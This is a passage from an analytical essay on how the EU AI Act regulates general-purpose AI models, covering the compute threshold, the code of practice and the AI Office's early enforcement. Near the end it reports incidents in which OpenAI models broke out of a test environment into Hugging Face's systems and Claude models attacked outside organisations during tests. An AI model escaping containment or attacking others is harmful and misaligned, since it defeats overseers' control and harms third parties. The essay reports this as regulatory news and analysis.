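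The December draft contained two alternatives for open-source models. One took them out of the Act's scope, apart from a few listed duties, and the other only exempted their providers from most of the duties in Article C. The adopted Act is closer to the second. Its scope exemption, as printed in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers open-source AI *systems* and does not mention models. Either exemption was a setback for Parliament, whose Article 28b had covered open-source models, and a benefit to companies such as Mistral that release their models openly.

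The codes lost some of their legal force under the December draft, which would eventually replace them with harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The draft also dropped the provision that might have let providers rely on the G7's voluntary code. It filled two gaps in Annex I by setting a deadline for the codes, nine months before the rules applied, and by letting the Commission write its own rules if no adequate code was ready. Article 56 keeps both ideas. The governments also kept some control, because the Commission still approves a code by implementing act.

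Article Z of Annex I, which set adapted high-risk requirements for general-purpose *systems*, is entirely missing from the December draft. The presidency had considered merging it into the article on responsibilities along the supply chain. Under that article as adopted (Article 25), a firm that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use legally becomes its provider and takes on the duties, and the original provider is largely relieved of them. Little of the Council's own 2022 approach therefore remained.

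### The example under the new test

The model from the earlier example, with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, uses three times as much training compute as the new threshold, so the law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. Its 12,000 business users no longer affect the result.

The developer also has to notify the Commission much earlier. Under Annex I the two weeks began when the model met a criterion. Under the December draft and the adopted Article 52, they can begin when it "becomes known" that the model will meet one. With six operations per parameter per token, training passes the threshold after

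10^25 ÷ (6 × 5 × 10^11) ≈ 3.3 × 10^12 tokens,

a third of the way through the data. But the developer can do this sum before training starts. Recital 112, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, makes the same point: training takes considerable planning, and developers allocate the compute in advance.

The developer can still try to rebut the classification, a right that Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* also describes, but its model is no longer below the compute threshold. It has to show that a model presumed to be among the most capable is an exception, free of such risks because of its specific characteristics. Releasing the weights openly would not help, because the open-source exemption does not cover the upper tier.

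If the developer had instead trained the same model on 2 trillion tokens, training would have taken 6 × 10^24 FLOPs, below the threshold, and the 12,000 users would not have obliged the developer to notify anyone. The Commission could still have designated the model under Annex XIII, where a model with 10,000 business users is presumed to have a high market impact (artificialintelligenceact.eu). But the Commission would have had to decide to do so, so a European start-up with a popular model trained with little compute was much safer than under Annex I.

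### Whose approach prevailed

During the talks, Agence Europe reported that the provisional agreement on models was close to the Commission's proposal, but after the deal it wrote that "the European Parliament's approach seems to have prevailed".

The wording of the drafts supports the earlier conclusion. Annex I contains the two tiers, the notification and rebuttal procedure, the alerts from scientists and the codes of practice, and the negotiators made most of their changes within its existing articles. Spain may have contributed some of the detail in Annex I, but the tiers and the codes were already in summaries of the 19 November draft.

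Agence Europe's later verdict holds if the deal is compared with the Franco-German-Italian non-paper. Parliament had insisted on binding duties, with codes as a complement, and it got them. The deal also provided for fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches, whereas the three governments had wanted no sanctions to apply at first. Parliament's negotiators won most of their 27 November requests, except on the environment, where they got little more than documentation and a plan for standards.

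The verdict is too generous when judged against Parliament's own mandate. The negotiators never restored the Article 28b duties that Annex I had left out, so Parliament had lost those points by 28 November at the latest, before the final bargaining began. The negotiators kept the Commission's design, which Parliament made stricter for a handful of companies.

According to Bertuzzi (2024) in Euractiv, France, Germany and Italy received the deal coldly and tried informally to influence the recitals, since the negotiators had already locked the operative articles. France looked for allies to win concessions or even form a blocking minority, which takes at least four governments. But Germany decided to support the text in the last week, and Italy chose not to oppose it. The ambassadors approved the Act unanimously on 2 February 2024. France attached conditions to its support, including a reassessment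 of the threshold and criteria for systemic risk.

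## What application of the law has shown

Providers have had to meet the AI Act's duties on GPAI models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. By December 2026, experience with the duties was enough to judge how some of the draft's choices work in practice, though providers had faced possible fines for only four months. That experience can't show whether the compromise improved the law, because it can't be compared with experience under Parliament's uniform duties or the self-regulation that France, Germany and Italy wanted. The leading American developers had also begun to publish safety policies before the duties applied, so good practice since then may have little to do with the Act.

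### Compute as the trigger

When the negotiators chose 10^25 FLOPs, Hacker could name only a handful of models above it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the training of large models, later identified 33 publicly disclosed ones, and the total is probably well above that by now. Many of its compute figures are estimates. Epoch AI calculates compute from the number of parameters and the amount of data, or from the hardware and the length of training, if developers publish them. Otherwise it estimates compute from benchmark scores. Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so for these it looked at users' preferences and the developer's computing resources. Outsiders therefore often can't be sure whether a model belongs in the upper tier, and the AI Office relies heavily on providers to notify it.

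*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the compute threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators who use a compute threshold must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

The Act's standard for high-impact capabilities rises whenever a better model appears, but the threshold for presuming them stays at 10^25. A model that only just crossed the threshold in 2026 was therefore probably well behind the frontier. Its provider can rebut the presumption, and should find this easier every year, but it still has to notify the Commission and assemble the evidence, and the AI Office has to review it.

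The European Commission lists the threshold among the parts of the Act it can change without new legislation. Parliament and the Council kept that power when they amended the Act in July 2026, and did not change the articles on classification. There is no sign that the Commission has used the power.

The Commission did explain how to count. Its guidelines of July 2025 follow Recital 111 of the Act and include computation that adds to a model's capabilities before release, so fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data count along with the main training run. This can decide a case. The smaller version of the model in the earlier example, with 500 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, needed 6 × 10^24 FLOPs. Suppose that another of the developer's models, with 1.5 trillion parameters, wrote 1.5 trillion of those tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per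 parameter per token, so the total becomes

6 × 10^24 + 2 × (1.5 × 10^12) × (1.5 × 10^12) ≈ 1.05 × 10^25 FLOPs,

which is just above the threshold.

The guidelines also use compute in two ways that the 2023 drafts did not. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOPs and it can generate language, images or video. A firm that modifies another company's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the full-sized model in the example, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOPs, the threshold would be 10^25, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. Both thresholds spare small companies a good deal of work, but they are the Commission's interpretation, and a court could disagree.

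This does not answer Google's objection that compute measures a model's inputs rather than its outputs. The usual reply is that the threshold only creates a presumption. That works for a large model that poses little risk, because its provider has a strong reason to contest the classification. It works less well for a small but dangerous model, because the provider has no reason to come forward and the Commission has to find and designate the model itself. In its guidance on AI agents, the Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in such a designation. Compute is a defensible way to choose which models to examine first, because it tracks benchmark performance and developers know the figure early. But it is a weak measure of risk, and it becomes less useful even for choosing models to examine as more of them qualify.

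### The code of practice

The code of practice has almost no precedent in EU law. A search of the EUR-Lex database finds only one other in the operative part of an EU act, a code for statistical authorities. Neither the Council nor Parliament had proposed one in its mandate. Legal scholars trace the idea to the Franco-German-Italian non-paper and criticise how the codes entered the Act, through hurried trilogues that left no public record.

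The link to the non-paper is plausible but hard to confirm. The Commission's draft contained codes only a day after the non-paper, which left very little time to devise them, and Google also asked for a code of practice in its paper on the tiers. The missing record matters more for interpreting the law, because some of the clauses on codes turned out to be ambiguous and nobody can look up what the negotiators meant by them.

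On 30 July 2024, the AI Office invited participants to help develop the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and it received 427 responses to a consultation. It gave the drafting to 13 unpaid independent experts, most of them from institutions outside the EU. After three public drafts, they finished the Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

The three governments had imagined that the rules would come from developers' own best practice, but the experts did not need the companies' consent and adopted some rules over participants' objections. Companies had better access to the experts through their own workshops, while other participants mostly had four plenary sessions in which few people could speak. The Act allows this difference because it kept the merely supporting role that Annex I gave civil society. Until July 2030, the experts need the AI Office's permission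 to disclose details of the drafting, so it is difficult to establish how much the workshops changed the text. No one voted on the code, so it is also unclear who is accountable for its content.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the upper tier. A provider that signs the safety and security chapter has to write a framework for managing systemic risk. For each model, it then identifies the risks, tests for them, uses criteria set in advance to decide whether they are acceptable, and takes measures to reduce them. It reports the results and any serious incidents to the AI Office. With some exceptions, it also has to have independent outsiders evaluate its models, which restores some of the external testing that Annex I had left out.

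Every assessment must cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over them. The legal definition of systemic risk is much broader than those four, and it was unclear whether a code should narrow it. In a note in the second draft, the AI Office pointed out that the Act already defines the term and suggested that Commission guidelines might be a better place to address the matter. Bias is not one of the four compulsory risks, although it had worried Parliament and Kutterer had feared that the definition might exclude it.

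Twenty-six companies signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, whose complaints had helped to stall the talks in 2023, also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign at all.

On 1 August 2025 the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, published assessments that found the code adequate. The Act also let the Commission approve a code by implementing act, and lawyers could not tell from the text which of the two steps was needed before a provider could rely on the code. The 2026 amendments removed the option of an implementing act. According to a recital in the text that the Council of the EU circulated in June 2026, codes "have limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity, so an assessment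 of adequacy is enough. The governments, which had insisted on implementing acts in 2023, now have a say mainly through the Board's opinion.

Article 53 binds every provider of a GPAI model, and Article 55 binds every provider in the upper tier, whether or not they sign the code, so it isn't fair to call this self-regulation. A provider that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying, as xAI must for transparency and copyright. Every provider also has to summarize its training content using a template that the AI Office wrote separately from the code. Signing mostly affects how the Commission treats a company. The Commission has promised signatories more trust and may reduce their fines, while other providers can expect more requests for information.

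The criticism is stronger on evidence, because the provider runs most of the tests and decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, two MEPs and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They argue that the most demanding duties rely on providers' self-declarations, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

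### Supervision by the Commission

The AI Office's evaluation unit is still small. It had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Even the low end of the forecast for 2028 would mean almost three upper-tier models per staff member, although many of those models will be old or near-copies of others. The 2026 amendments promise the Office "adequate resources" but leave the amount to the ordinary budget procedure.

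As 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

National supervision offers a rough comparison. By March 2026, only eight member states had reportedly told the Commission that they had set up a single contact point for market surveillance, which was due the previous August. A contact point is only an administrative first step, and governments might have moved faster if they had been responsible for the largest models. Still, the delay supports the choice in the November 2023 drafts to put those models under one authority.

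The final amending act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left the tiers and the duties on models unchanged but gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many AI *systems* whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying model. ChatGPT is one example. There are exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure, policing and the courts. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the new powers to 2 August 2026. For these systems, the Office can inspect business premises in the EU, make a company's commitments binding and impose daily penalties. The amendments did not add a matching inspection power for models.

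EU lawmakers have postponed most of the rules for high-risk applications, to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. France, Germany and Italy had wanted the Act to regulate applications rather than the technology itself. The Commission can now fine the developer of a model, but the high-risk requirements for a hiring tool built on that model do not yet apply.

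The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of upper-tier models about their duties under Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes a change from the "very cooperative" approach of the first year. Mätzler reads the requests as a sign that the Office expects companies to have their documents ready. The Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for firms that build on others' models.

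In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its Claude models had attacked outside organisations during tests. Benifei, Parliament's former co-rapporteur, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. In October the Commission asked both companies for information. According to Uuk, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security.

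Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation, but a Commission spokesperson said in December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Stanciuc also cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. There is no public record of a fine under the rules on GPAI models.

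The Commission's case may depend on a clause from the 2023 drafts. Annex I excluded models used before release for research and prototyping from the definition of a GPAI model, and the adopted Act keeps this exclusion. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. On a strict reading, a company has no duties under the Act for a model it has only tested internally, whatever the model does during the test. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Article 55 gives that view some support because it requires upper-tier providers to assess and reduce risks that may arise from a model's development as well as its release and use. The argument is strongest if the model under test, or a close version of it, was already on the EU market. Otherwise, the Commission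 would have to argue that a duty attached to marketed models also covers laboratory work on their successors.
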